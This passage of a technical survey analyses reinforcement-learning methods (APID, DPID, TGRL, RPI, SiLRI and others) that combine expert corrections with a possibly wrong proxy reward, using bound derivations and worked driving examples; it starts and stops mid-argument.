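The theorem concerns a single iteration with n reward samples and m expert examples. It bounds the average squared Bellman error of the estimate, which is the amount by which the estimate fails to satisfy the Bellman equation for the current policy. With high probability, this error is at most the sum of three parts:

- a sampling error proportional to √(n + m)/n
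- the cost of compromising between the reward data and the expert
- further sampling terms that shrink as n and m grow

The compromise term comes from comparing APID's estimate with the true value functions of the current policy and the expert. Since the estimate minimises the objective, neither function can give a lower objective value, apart from sampling error. The current policy's function has no Bellman error but may violate the expert's margins. The expert's function may violate fewer margins, but it has a Bellman error if the two policies differ. The bound uses whichever function gives the lower objective value, including the penalty for complexity.

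If reward samples greatly outnumber expert examples and α approaches 0, the bound can fall in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it requires eight times as much reward data. But as α approaches 0, the expert has almost no influence on the result. The theorem therefore shows that a lightly weighted expert does little harm, but it doesn't establish how much the expert helps.

The bound becomes useless when expert examples far outnumber reward samples. With n = 10,000 reward samples and m = 100 expert examples, √(n + m)/n is about 0.01. Swapping the numbers raises it to about 1, although the total amount of data is the same. Expert examples show which actions are good, but not how much reward the current policy earns. If that policy is very different from the expert's, only reward data can reveal its values. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing a large α in this case and proving a bound on imitation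 errors instead.

The constants are also large. Suppose values lie between −10 and 10, rewards between −1 and 1, n is 10,000 and m is 100. With λ = 1/√(n + m), as in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the first part of the bound alone is at least 64. The bound is on squared error, so the theorem allows a typical error of 8.

The proof makes several further assumptions:

- The learner knows the Bellman operator exactly. In practice it has only samples, and the experiments used an adjusted loss to avoid the sampling bias that Piot and colleagues also had to deal with.
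- All samples are independent and come from fixed distributions. Kim and colleagues note that standard techniques can relax the independence assumption.
- The learner can represent the value function of every policy exactly.

To extend their analysis from one iteration to the final policy, Kim and colleagues refer to results like those of Farahmand and colleagues, but they do not work out the combined bound.

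### The car-braking tests

In Kim and colleagues' main simulation, a car must accelerate from 2 to 7 metres per second and then hold that speed. The agent can press or release either pedal or do nothing, and its reward is −10 times the error in speed. Each iteration added 500 steps of experience. They averaged results over 10 runs and compared APID with pure imitation and with LSPI, a form of approximate policy iteration that gives the expert's data no special role.

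With only 15 examples from an optimal expert, imitation did worst because it had too little data. APID did better on average than LSPI and varied much less between runs. In another test with 100 examples, half of the expert's actions were random. APID and LSPI both overcame these errors by learning from the reward, and imitation again did worse.

Another experiment compared APID with DAgger, which received 100 new expert examples in every iteration. When the expert was optimal, the two methods did equally well. When a quarter of the expert's actions were random, DAgger's policy kept getting worse, while APID still learned a good one.

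In *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, Kim and colleagues knew how good the expert was, and they gave each expert example a weight, α, of 1 if the expert was optimal and 0.01 otherwise. In the reviews that NIPS published, a reviewer asked what would happen with an adversarial expert. Kim and colleagues answered that the designer would set α to 0. The reviewer replied that the question was about an expert who is adversarial without anyone knowing it.

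A test on a real robot used one demonstration of a route around boxes and a couch. The robot gathered about 160 more data points per iteration, and training took around 18 minutes in total. By the eleventh iteration, it reached the goal in 36.1 seconds on average, compared with 35.9 for the demonstration. The robot never reached the goal with LSPI or pure imitation. With pure imitation, it kept running into the couch because its errors compounded.

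### DPID adds the expert to the choice of action

Chemali and Lazaric avoided APID's conflict by leaving the value estimates alone. Their method, DPID (Direct Policy Iteration with Demonstrations), treats the improvement step as *classification*, which means learning to assign the right label to each case. Here the cases are states and the labels are actions. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The program draws a set of states from a distribution chosen in advance.
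2. In each state it tries every action, follows the current policy for H more steps, and adds up the discounted rewards. Such a trial run is a *rollout*. Several rollouts per action give an average Q̂(s, a).
3. The program adds the expert's examples, which stay the same throughout.
4. It picks the policy π, from a given class of policies, that minimises the joint loss

L(π) = average over the rollout states of [ max over a of Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, π(s)) ] + α · (share of expert examples where π picks a different action)

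The *reward loss* in the first part weights each mistake by how much reward it loses. The expert part gives every disagreement with the expert the same penalty, α. Setting α to 0 gives DPI, an earlier method that Lazaric and colleagues analysed, and an infinite α gives pure imitation.

This approach can solve the problem with states s0 and s1 that the margin loss could not. In s1, the proxy gives 2 for action a and 0.8 for b, and the labeller correctly marks b. Suppose the rollouts start equally often from both states. Choosing b adds half of the 1.2 difference, or 0.6, to the reward loss, and choosing a adds α to the expert loss, so the learner picks b if α is above 0.6. In the next iteration, rollouts that continue from s0 follow the new policy and take b. This earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, less than the 1 for stopping, so the agent stops. A rollout contains only rewards that the agent received,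 so no inflated value reaches s0.

Deriving a policy from values can also go wrong when the expert is imperfect. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs tasks in which the expert picks one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The learner must derive its policy from a class of value functions that meets only a weak condition, and these functions can give both actions the same value. The learner then picks each action half the time and falls short of the expert by an amount proportional to the length of the task, even if it can ask the expert unlimited questions.

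### The guarantee for one iteration

DPID's first theorem compares the learned policy with the best one in the class. With high probability, its joint loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most 2(ε_RL + α · ε_E). The sampling errors ε_RL and ε_E shrink roughly as 1/√N_RL and 1/√N_E, where N_RL is the number of rollout states and N_E the number of expert examples. Two more inequalities follow, shown here without the sampling errors:

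- **Reward loss of the learned policy** ≤ lowest possible reward loss + α · (how often the policy with that loss disagrees with the expert)
- **α · disagreement of the learned policy with the expert** ≤ α · (lowest possible disagreement) + (reward loss of the policy that imitates best)

The learner can satisfy both signals if they favour similar policies. Otherwise, α determines which guarantee is useful. Suppose the policy with the lowest reward loss disagrees with the expert in 25% of states. At α = 1, the expert examples can add up to 0.25 to the reward loss, but at α = 0.01 they can add only 0.0025. However, a small α weakens the guarantee of imitation. If the best imitator has a reward loss of 0.05, dividing the second inequality by α = 0.01 allows extra disagreement of up to 5, or 500%, which is useless as a bound because disagreement cannot exceed 100%.

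The sampling errors are also large for realistic numbers of labels. With 1,500 labels and a fairly simple class of policies, whose *VC dimension* (a standard measure of flexibility) is 10, ε_E is about 0.59, or 59 percentage points, at a confidence setting of δ = 0.01. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 390,000 labels. Testing the finished policy on labels not used in training would give a much tighter estimate.

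### From one iteration to the whole run

The analysis of a whole run rests on two inequalities about the suboptimality gap, which Chemali and Lazaric prove state by state. The *improvement inequality* concerns learning from rewards. In a simplified form, with ℓ as the largest reward loss in any state, it is

gap of the new policy ≤ γ · (gap of the old policy) + ℓ/(1 − γ)

Each iteration therefore multiplies the old gap by γ but adds a new error. At γ = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.005, the new error is at most 0.05 per iteration, and in the long run the gap falls to 0.5 or less.

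The *expert inequality* concerns imitation. If the true reward lies between −R and R, then

gap of the new policy ≤ gap of the expert + 2R/(1 − γ) · (discounted number of disagreements along the expert's path)

The proof works like DAgger's, except that the expert controls the start of the run instead of the end. The bound therefore depends on disagreements in the states the expert visits, rather than those the learner visits, as in DAgger. Each disagreement causes a loss of at most 2R/(1 − γ), the difference between the highest and lowest possible values, discounted by γ for every earlier step.

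*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) applies this argument to a program of explicit rules that imitates a neural network. The number of states is finite and how often the program and the network disagree can be calculated exactly, so every run produces a certified upper bound on the reward the program might lose.

### The three-way minimum

Applying the two inequalities over K iterations proves DPID's main theorem, that the final policy's gap is at most the smallest of A, B and C. Let d_k be the share of expert examples where policy k disagrees with the expert, and let ℓ now be the largest *average* reward loss in any improvement step that the term covers.

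| Term | Bound | When it is small |
|---|---|---|
| A | gap of the expert + 2R · c_E · d_K/(1 − γ)² | The expert is good and the final policy imitates it closely |
| B | the smallest value over all j of γ^(K−j) · A_j + c · ℓ/(1 − γ)² | An earlier policy j was close to a decent expert, and later steps improved on it |
| C | 2γ^K · R/(1 − γ) + c · ℓ/(1 − γ)² | The learner improves accurately from rewards for many iterations |

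A_j is term A for the policy at iteration j, apart from a slightly different factor c_E. (Chemali and Lazaric print the first part of C as γ^K/(1 − γ), but the version by Lazaric and colleagues contains the factor 2R, which the proof needs.)

Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the final policy disagrees with the expert in 1% of states. If c_E is 1, the second part of A is 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2. Values range from −10 to 10, so the policy falls short of the expert by at most a tenth of the range. The bound is 2 because the discounted steps of an endless run add up to 10, so 1% disagreement amounts to a tenth of a step, and a full step of disagreement can lower the value by at most 20. With γ = 0.99, the same 1% would give 200, which is the entire range of values, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

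The same argument in reverse shows that a policy with 1% disagreement can't outperform the expert by more than 2. A learner that closely copies a weak expert therefore can't be near-optimal.

B describes how the expert can give learning a head start. Suppose the expert's gap is 3, the policy after the first iteration disagrees with the expert in 1% of states, and 19 more iterations follow. Suppose also that ℓ is 0.005 and c is 1. By the end, the policy has moved away from the expert and disagrees in 5% of states. The terms are then:

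- A = 3 + 10 = 13
- B = 0.9¹⁹ × 5 + 0.5, or about 1.2
- C = 0.9²⁰ × 20 + 0.5, or about 2.9

After 60 iterations, B and C would both be between 0.5 and 0.55. In these bounds, the expert mainly saves time, and the remaining error comes from learning from rewards.

The factors c_E and c allow for a mismatch between the states in the data and the states that matter. If the examples are distributed like the expert's discounted state visits, c_E is 1. Suppose instead that the expert spends 10% of its time in heavy traffic but only 1% of the examples come from there. Then c_E is at least 10. All of the 1% disagreement could be in heavy traffic, so the extra loss could be 20.

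For C, the rollout states must cover every state the agent might reach by following the best policy for a while and then one of its own policies. If they miss some of those states completely, c is infinite. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares this requirement with that of *conservative policy iteration*, which mixes only a little of each new policy into the old one. Conservative policy iteration needs data covering only the states that the best policy visits, so its guarantee can be arbitrarily better. But it may need on the order of 1/ε² iterations to reach an error of ε, while the standard scheme needs about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 10,000 iterations compared with 46.

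### Tests with unreliable experts

Chemali and Lazaric tested DPID on randomly generated environments with 15 states and three actions. For each action, rewards were 1 or −1 in a fifth of the states and 0 elsewhere. They repeated each test 100 times with two weights for the expert, 0.01 and 1 per example. One set of tests used 15 expert examples, about one per state, and added 50 reward samples in each iteration.

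| Expert | DPID with the small weight | DPID with the large weight |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | Better than reward alone | Better than reward alone, with a stronger early effect |
| Wrong 25% of the time | Better than reward alone | Worse than reward alone |
| Wrong 50% of the time | About the same as reward alone | Worse than reward alone |

An expert who is wrong a quarter of the time can therefore help or harm the same learner, depending on the weight α. This is consistent with the first theorem, in which α multiplies the harm that disagreement with the expert can cause.

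In a second set of tests, the total stayed at 1,500 samples while the number from the expert grew from 50 to 1,000. With an optimal expert, DPID and DAgger both approached the best policy, while learning from reward alone levelled off. With the unreliable experts, DAgger did worst and DPID with the small weight did best. Even an expert who was wrong half the time became more useful with more examples, because the errors were random. Chemali and Lazaric did not test an expert who always makes the same mistake.

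In a harder version of the problem, each state was described by only six yes-or-no features. With 50 optimal examples, DPID still converged to the best policy, but DPI and APID did noticeably worse than with the exact state. On the car-braking task, DPID quickly learned a very good policy and APID improved slowly. When half of the expert's actions were random, the larger weight again made DPID worse.

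### A stronger guarantee for near-optimal experts

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves how much reward data demonstrations can save. The learner first clones the expert from complete runs. It then learns from rewards, minus a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and the clone. The guarantee is

gap of the final policy ≤ gap of the expert + ε_RL + λ · KL(expert, clone)

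where ε_RL is the error in maximising the penalised reward and KL measures how far the clone is from the expert. The proof is short. The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, and its penalised value is its true value minus λ · KL(expert, clone). The learner's penalised value is at most ε_RL below that, and removing the learner's own penalty can only raise its value.

If the clone is accurate, the designer can choose a large λ with little downside, which leaves the learner fewer plausible policies to explore. The number of runs with rewards that is enough to reach a final error of ε scales as 1/(N · ε²), where N is the number of demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations halves it. This holds only if the expert is within ε/2 of the best policy. The method can also learn its reward from pairwise preferences, provided those preferences follow the true reward.

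### When the reward is only a proxy

None of these theorems covers the case where the reward is wrong, but DPID's can be extended to cover it. The extension below is a short derivation, not a published result.

Term A holds unchanged for the true reward even if the rollouts return the proxy reward, because the expert inequality uses no reward data. The inequality depends only on the bounds on the true reward, the expert's true gap and the rate of disagreement. It therefore applies to a policy found by any method, including ICoPro.

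If the expert labeller loses at most κ (the labeller shortfall) per step in every state they would visit, including states without labels, the expert's gap is at most κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.05, γ = 0.9, R = 1, c_E = 1 and 1% disagreement, A is at most 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, however bad the proxy is.

B and C do depend on the rewards in the rollouts, so they now bound the gap under the proxy. If the proxy is never off by more than η, converting that gap to the true reward adds at most 2η/(1 − γ), by the same argument as for a proxy that is close everywhere. The full bound is then

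J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ min{ A, B̃ + 2η/(1 − γ), C̃ + 2η/(1 − γ) }

where B̃ and C̃ are the two terms calculated with the proxy. B̃ includes the expert's gap under the proxy, which can be large even for a perfect expert if the proxy undervalues what the expert does. (We convert the reward only once, at the end. Correcting the reward loss in every iteration would give a much weaker bound, with an added term of 2η/(1 − γ)³.)

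The next table gives A and C for γ = 0.9, R = 1 and mismatch factors of 1. The reward loss contributes 0.5 where the learner follows the proxy, and K is large enough that the starting policy can be ignored. The learner disagrees with the expert in 20% of states if α is small and in 1% if α is large.

| Proxy error η | Expert's gap | Weight α | A | C̃ + 2η/(1 − γ) | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
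| 0.01 | 5 | small | 45 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 5 | large | 7 | at least 3 | between 3 and 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | small | 40.2 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | large | 2.2 | at least 10 | 2.2 |

The minimum guarantees that the learner matches the better signal only if the designer chooses the right α. With an accurate proxy and a weak expert, a large α holds the learner within 2 of the expert, so its gap is at least 3. With a poor proxy and a good expert, a small α loses the protection of term A. Chemali and Lazaric suggest adapting α during training based on how the current policy compares with the expert, but that comparison may be wrong when it relies on a proxy.

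The extended bound is also no lower when the two signals err in different places. In the earlier example with a lorry and a bridge, the best combination of the signals loses nothing. But the labeller's average loss is 0.95, so A is at least 0.95, and the proxy's error of 2 adds 40 to both B and C. The lowest guarantee is therefore 0.95, which the learner could get by copying the labeller and ignoring the proxy.

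The guarantee in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* is more sensitive to a wrong reward, because its proof compares the learner with the expert by their rewards. Over a run of H steps, the same conversion can add as much as 2ηH to the bound, which is 10 when H = 100 and η = 0.05. A larger λ would hold the policy closer to the clone, but the published bound has no separate term like A that would make use of this.

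### Other differences from sparse corrections

DPID's analysis assumes two actions, mainly for simplicity. Lazaric and colleagues extended the corresponding results for DPI to any finite number of actions by using a different measure of the policy class's flexibility. The expert inequality holds for any number of actions without changes.

The rollouts are a more serious obstacle. The program must be able to put the agent into any chosen state and try every action from there, which is possible in a simulator but rarely on a road. Rollouts also take many steps. At γ = 0.9, each needs about 44 steps before the remaining rewards can contribute less than 1% of the maximum return. With 1,000 states, the driving simulator's five actions and one rollout per action, an iteration takes 220,000 steps, compared with 150,000 for ICoPro's entire driving run. Lazaric and colleagues show that one rollout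 per action is enough, and that extra rollouts should be used to cover more states.

The largest mismatch between DPID and ICoPro is where the labels come from. DPID's expert examples come from a fixed distribution, and term A is useful only if that distribution covers the states the expert would visit. ICoPro's corrections come from states the agent visits. If they never include a situation that the labeller would often drive into, c_E is infinite and term A gives no guarantee.

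Term A can be restated for the states the agent itself visits by having the expert finish the run, as in DAgger's proof. If d is how often the finished policy disagrees with the labeller, weighted by the policy's discounted state visits, the policy falls short of the labeller by at most 2R · d/(1 − γ)². Designers could estimate d with a separate set of labels. They would sample each state by running the finished policy and stopping it with probability 1 − γ at each step, a method that Scherrer also describes. The labeller would then have to name an action in that state, even if the agent's action looks fine.

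If the policy matches the labeller in all of 300 such states, we can be 95% confident that d is below 1%. At γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the policy's value is then at most 2 below the labeller's. At γ = 0.99, the same guarantee would take about 30,000 labels. Fewer labels could be enough if the labeller can recover from the agent's mistakes with little loss of value. If u is the limit on the loss from one mistake in DAgger's bound, the shortfall is at most u · d/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, u = 5 and 1% disagreement, this is at most 5, on a scale of values from −100 to 100.

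## How should the learner decide which signal to trust?

ICoPro gives imitation and reward equal weight in every state, and DPID also requires a single weight α, chosen before training. Whether one weight can work in every state depends on how much higher the proxy scores the wrong action than the right one in the states where it misranks them.

Take the drives that start either behind the lorry or before the bridge. Suppose the learner maximises the proxy value minus a penalty w for departing from the labeller's action. Behind the lorry, the proxy prefers cutting in by 0.9, so the learner follows the correct label if w is above 0.9. At the bridge, the proxy prefers keeping speed by 1.9, so the learner ignores the wrong label if w is below 1.9. Any w between these numbers gets both states right. But suppose the nervous labeller brakes more gently and the mistake at the bridge costs only 0.5:

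| Weight w | Behind the lorry | At the bridge | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 everywhere | Cut in | Keep speed | 0.55 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.9 everywhere | Cut in | Slow down | 0.8 |
| Above 0.9 everywhere | Wait | Slow down | 0.25 |
| Above 0.9 behind the lorry, below 0.5 at the bridge | Wait | Keep speed | 0 |

The best imitation weight also changes during training. If the weight never falls, the labeller's mistakes continue to bias the learner, as with ICoPro's labels. Suppose the best steering angle is 0 degrees and the labeller steers at 3. If the reward loss is the squared error and the imitation loss is 0.5 times the squared distance from the label, the total loss is lowest at 3 × 0.5/1.5 = 1 degree, however long training lasts. *I-SDPO* (2026) predicts a similar lasting bias when a language model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, if the copy's errors and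 its weight both persist.

### One weight that adapts during training

Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, set the weight by comparing two policies. The main policy π learns from the reward and a teacher, while an auxiliary policy π_R learns from the reward alone. Let J_R be a policy's value under the reward the learner receives, and let D(π) measure how unlikely the teacher would be to take the main policy's actions. The problem is

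maximise J_R(π) − α · D(π), subject to J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_R)

The method replaces the constraint with a price λ for falling short of it, known as a *Lagrange multiplier*. After collecting terms, the main policy maximises

J_R(π) − α/(1 + λ) · D(π)

and after each round of training the multiplier changes by the rule

λ ← λ − μ · [ J_R(π) − J_R(π_R) ], but never below 0

where μ is a step size. If the main policy earns more than the auxiliary one, the teacher seems to be helping, so λ falls and the teacher's weight rises, up to a maximum of α. If it earns less, the weight falls towards 0. (The published pseudocode has a plus sign in this rule, which would do the opposite, but the derivation gives a minus.) In the experiments α was 3 and λ started at 9, so the teacher's weight started at 0.3.

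Shenfeld and colleagues prove that there is no *duality gap*, meaning that the version with a penalty has the same optimal value as the version with a constraint. They assume that the reward and the disagreement are bounded and that the auxiliary policy always stays slightly below the optimum. A second part of the theorem covers the limit as the auxiliary policy improves, assuming that policy's value rises steadily and converges. Neither part shows that training a neural network will find the solution.

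In the hardest test, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen using only touch, while its teacher could observe the pen's position. The success rate was 47% with reward alone, 54% with imitation alone and 73% with TGRL, compared with 78% for the teacher. TGRL also did better than versions with a fixed weight. In a simple maze, a teacher that reached the goal in only 40% of runs trained a student that always reached it. In a harder maze, the student of an equally weak teacher succeeded 65% of the time.

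TGRL still uses the same weight in every state. An earlier method, ADVISOR, trains a pure imitator and gives the teacher less weight in states where the imitator can't match it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this adjustment can come too late. In the simple maze, the teacher can see which of two cells holds the goal, but the student has to press a button to find out. The imitator matches the teacher until the corridor forks, so ADVISOR keeps the teacher's weight high until then, and by that point the student has walked past the button. Different weights on the teacher's labels wouldn't help, because the teacher never presses the button. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) shows that reweighting cannot teach a student an action the teacher never takes, such as zooming in on a detail that the teacher can already see. The student has to learn that action from another source, such as the reward.

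### Comparing values state by state

A learner with several experts can ask which of them would do best from the current state. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, developed this idea in a method called MAMBA. Let V^k(s) be the expected total reward if expert k takes over in state s and finishes the run. The benchmark is

f(s) = max over k of V^k(s)

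A learner that always follows the expert with the highest value does at least as well as every expert, from every state. This is because the learner can stay with its current expert after each step, and it switches only if another expert's value is at least as high.

Following the best expert can still miss a good combination. Suppose a drive passes a lorry, worth 1 if the driver handles it well, and then a bridge, worth 1.2. Driver A handles only the lorry well and driver B only the bridge. B has the higher value at the start, so the learner follows B throughout and earns 1.2. A fixed half-and-half mixture earns 1.1 on average. MAMBA looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest

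r(s, a) + E[ f(s′) ]

A's action earns 1 at the lorry and leaves B's 1.2 available at the bridge, so the learner earns 2.2.

In practice the learner has to estimate the experts' values by letting them finish runs. MAMBA picks an expert at random for this. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, instead pick the one with the highest optimistic estimate. They prove that the number of visits to a state needed to identify the best of K experts there is at most of the order of

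K + (sum over experts of H²/Δ²) · log(K/δ)

where H is the length of a run, Δ is how far an expert falls short of the best one and δ is the allowed chance of error. For two experts, H = 100, Δ = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is several hundred visits to a single state, ignoring constants.

Both methods keep imitating even if every expert is bad. Robust Policy Improvement (RPI) avoids this by adding the learner's own policy to the list of experts (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023, *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*). Where the learner has the highest estimated value, RPI does ordinary reinforcement learning, and elsewhere it learns from the best expert. Five networks estimate each value, and the spread of their estimates measures the uncertainty. When RPI chooses which policy will finish a practice run, it adds the uncertainty to the experts' values and subtracts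 it from the learner's, which favors the experts. But when it updates the learner's policy, it falls back on the learner's own value if the highest estimate is too uncertain.

RPI's guarantee for N rounds of training has the form

expected value of the best learned policy ≥ average of f_m over starting states + g − ε_class − regret

- **f_m** is the highest value among the experts and the learner's own policy at an earlier round m.
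- **g** is the gain available from looking one step ahead, which is never negative.
- **ε_class** is the loss from policies that the learner cannot represent.
- **regret** is the average loss per round from learning gradually. It includes random noise, which shrinks as 1/√N, and the bias in the value estimates, which more rounds do not remove.

The RPI paper concludes that this bound is at least as good as MAMBA's because f_m is never below the best expert's value. But the bound's other terms also depend on f_m, and the proof doesn't compare them.

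Like AggreVaTe, RPI needs experts who finish runs and a reward for every step, so ICoPro's corrections are not enough. It was also tested without people, on eight simulated tasks where the experts were saved copies of partly trained agents. RPI scored higher than MAMBA, MAMBA's successor, and pure reinforcement learning on all eight.

A learner can make a similar comparison between single actions. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026), the robot compares the estimated value of its own action with that of a stored action, often a human's, and imitates whichever is higher. With this method, a real robot learned to insert a USB plug with 99% success in 30 minutes, while an established method took about five hours. Wang and Wang warn that poor early estimates can lead the robot to imitate the worse action, and they leave a formal analysis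 for later. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) uses estimated values to weight a teacher's actions, but doesn't treat them as a reliable way to filter out the teacher's errors. Before the agent's first success, the estimates may contain almost no information.

### Using the human's consistency

Another approach is to trust people where they act consistently. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, recorded human-controlled robot arms hanging a decorative knot on a hook. The actions were nearly the same each time when the arms picked up the knot, but varied in the steps that required precision.

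Their method, SiLRI, fits a model to the human's actions that predicts an average action h(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for each state. The learner then solves

maximise J_R(π), subject to ‖π(s) − h(s)‖ ≤ k · σ(s) for every state s

where k is a constant. Each state has its own multiplier λ(s), which a network computes, and the policy minimises the average of

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − h(s)‖² ] / (1 + λ(s))

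The multiplier rises in states where the policy is too far from the human and falls towards 0 where it is close enough. In training, "too far" means that the squared distance exceeds 6σ(s) + 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues compared SiLRI with HG-DAgger, which only imitates, and ConRFT, which combines the reward with imitation at a fixed weight. The table gives success rates over 15 trials, first under normal conditions and then when somebody moved the object during the task.

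| Task | HG-DAgger | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93%, 7% | 100%, 47% | 100%, 93% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 53%, 27% | 47%, 27% | 67%, 47% |
| Hang the knot | 53%, 27% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87%, 27% | 87%, 60% | 87%, 80% |

Some differences are small; 67% and 53%, for example, are only two trials apart. The advantage is clearest in the knot task, where HG-DAgger got worse during training as imperfect interventions accumulated. When Zhao and colleagues replaced λ(s) with a constant 0.5 in the bin task, the only task where they tried this, the robot learned quickly at first but later declined in the same way.

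Their only theorem uses a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the human to limit the distance between their average actions. It assumes that both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, σ(s), in every direction. If the divergence is at most ε, the squared distance is at most 2ε · σ(s)². The published limit is tighter, but the last step of the proof doesn't justify it. The theorem does not cover convergence or success at the task.

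A single tolerance per state may also be too coarse, since a person can be consistent about a gripper's height but not its sideways position. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate tolerance for each dimension of the action. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, it averaged a 91% success rate, compared with 58% for the best alternative.

### When the reward is only a proxy

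TGRL and RPI use the reward to decide whether the human is right. This makes sense if the reward is correct but hard to learn from, as in a maze where the learner is rewarded only at the goal. A proxy reward, however, contains the errors that the human was supposed to correct.

In the earlier two-action example, the proxy gives 1 for a and 0 for b, and the labeller always marks b. Suppose the labeller is right, TGRL starts with α = 3, λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, and choosing a counts as a disagreement of 1. The teacher's weight of 3 exceeds the proxy's preference of 1, so the main policy correctly chooses b. But the auxiliary policy chooses a and earns 1 more under the proxy, so every update raises λ by 0.1. After 20 updates the teacher's weight has fallen to 3/(1 + 2) = 1, and after one more the main policy switches to a and stays there. In general, once the auxiliary policy is optimal for the proxy,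 the constraint allows only policies that are also optimal for the proxy, so the labels can only break ties between them.

RPI fails in the same way, because under the proxy the labeller's policy has value 0 and a policy that chooses *a* has value 1. RPI's guarantee holds for the proxy, but the learner earns nothing under the true reward. More accurate value estimates would only make the learner reject the correct label more reliably.

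SiLRI behaves differently because its tolerance depends on the human's consistency and not on the reward. If we apply its rule to this example, a labeller who always marks b has no spread, so the learner keeps choosing b. But it would also choose b if the labeller were wrong:

| Method | Loss if the labeller is right | Loss if the proxy is right |
|---|---|---|
| TGRL and RPI | 1 | 0 |
| SiLRI | 0 | 1 |

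The learner sees the same data in both worlds, so no rule for weighting the two signals can succeed in both. SiLRI would put the most trust in a driver who always intervenes, and it would rely on the proxy reward where a labeller hesitates.

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on their study of human interventions, also makes the reward the deciding signal in the end. It adds a bonus to the reward for each human action. One network learns values with the bonus and guides the policy, but it takes its estimates of future value from a second network that learns from the reward alone. This avoids the flaw in the margin loss by keeping the bonus from spreading to earlier states.

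In the earlier example with states s0 and s1, a bonus of 1.5 raises the value of the labelled action b from 0.8 to 2.3, above the proxy's value of 2 for a. The second network's value for b is still 0.8, so continuing from s0 is worth 0.72 and the agent correctly stops. But the agent gets no bonus when it chooses b itself in s1. Once its own choices make up more than a fifth of the records of b, the average bonus falls below 1.2 and the agent returns to a, unless the person steps in again. This example leaves out Q-OIL's imitation term. Teegavarapu and colleagues consider the fading bonus an advantage, because the actions of their fully trained policies had higher estimated values than the humans' corrections. That comparison relied on the task reward, which was also the measure of success in their tests.

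None of these experiments tested the methods with a reward that specified the wrong goal. In SiLRI, the reward came from an image classifier that decided whether the robot had succeeded, and the operator used a foot pedal to correct the classifier's mistakes during training.

### Other ways to settle disagreements

Designers could compare policies by a small set of true outcomes instead of the proxy. They could train one policy on the proxy, one on the labels and one on both, have reliable evaluators score some runs of each from 0 to 1, and keep the policy with the highest average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 960 scored runs per policy give 95% confidence that the chosen policy is within 0.1 of the best of the three. A margin of 0.2 requires only 240 runs per policy. With the same confidence and margin, the chosen policy would do at least nearly as well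 as the one trained on the better signal, whatever the errors in either signal.

Setting a separate weight in each state would take far more runs. Even a choice between two experts can take several hundred runs from a single state, so designers would have to group similar states. TGRL also updates its multiplier throughout training, and every new policy would need newly scored runs. Scoring true outcomes is therefore more practical for a final choice or at a few checkpoints. The evaluators must also not share the labeller's bias.

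With a second labeller, the learner could take a majority vote between the two labellers and the proxy. Suppose there are two actions, each labeller is wrong in 5% of states, the proxy is wrong in 10%, and all the errors are independent. The majority is then wrong in 1.2% of states. But if both labellers share a habit that misleads them in 3% of states, the majority is wrong in at least those 3%. In SiLRI, adding a second person's data would increase the spread where the two people disagreed, which could reveal that the first person's consistency was only a personal habit. However, the proxy would then have more influence there.

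Designers could also limit how far the weight may move. TGRL caps the teacher's weight but sets no minimum. If the penalty for choosing an unlabelled action is always at least w_min, the proxy can override a label only where it scores another action more than w_min above the labelled one. In the two-action example, any w_min above 1 would protect the correct label, but it would also protect a wrong one.

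A bound on the proxy's error would give a principled value for w_min. If the proxy reward is never off by more than η, its optimal Q-values are off by at most η/(1 − γ). If they favour one action over another by more than 2η/(1 − γ), that action really is better, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. Setting w_min to 2η/(1 − γ) therefore lets the proxy override a label only in such cases. At η = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, w_min is 1. In the lorry example η is 2, so w_min is 40, and the proxy could never override any label, including the wrong one at the bridge.

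## What would a proof that the combination works have to show?

A proof would have to bound the loss under the true reward when both the corrections and the proxy reward may be wrong. The simplest such bound applies to a learner that treats every label as a rule. The derivations below are short and are not published results.

### A guarantee for a learner that obeys every label

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest proxy value among those that take the labelled action in every labelled state. The bound depends on two numbers:

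- **η_L** is the largest reward error over the state-action pairs that the labels still allow. These are all actions in unlabelled states, but only the labelled action in a labelled state.
- **κ** is the labeller shortfall, the most that a labelled action loses under the true reward if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

The guarantee is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (κ + 2η_L)/(1 − γ)

The proof compares both policies with a third, π_c, which takes the labelled action in labelled states and the best action everywhere else.

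**From π\* to π_c.** In any state, π_c's action loses at most κ if the agent acts optimally afterwards. But the agent continues with π_c, so it may lose more from the next state onwards. If D is the largest total loss from any state, then D ≤ κ + γD, which gives D ≤ κ/(1 − γ).

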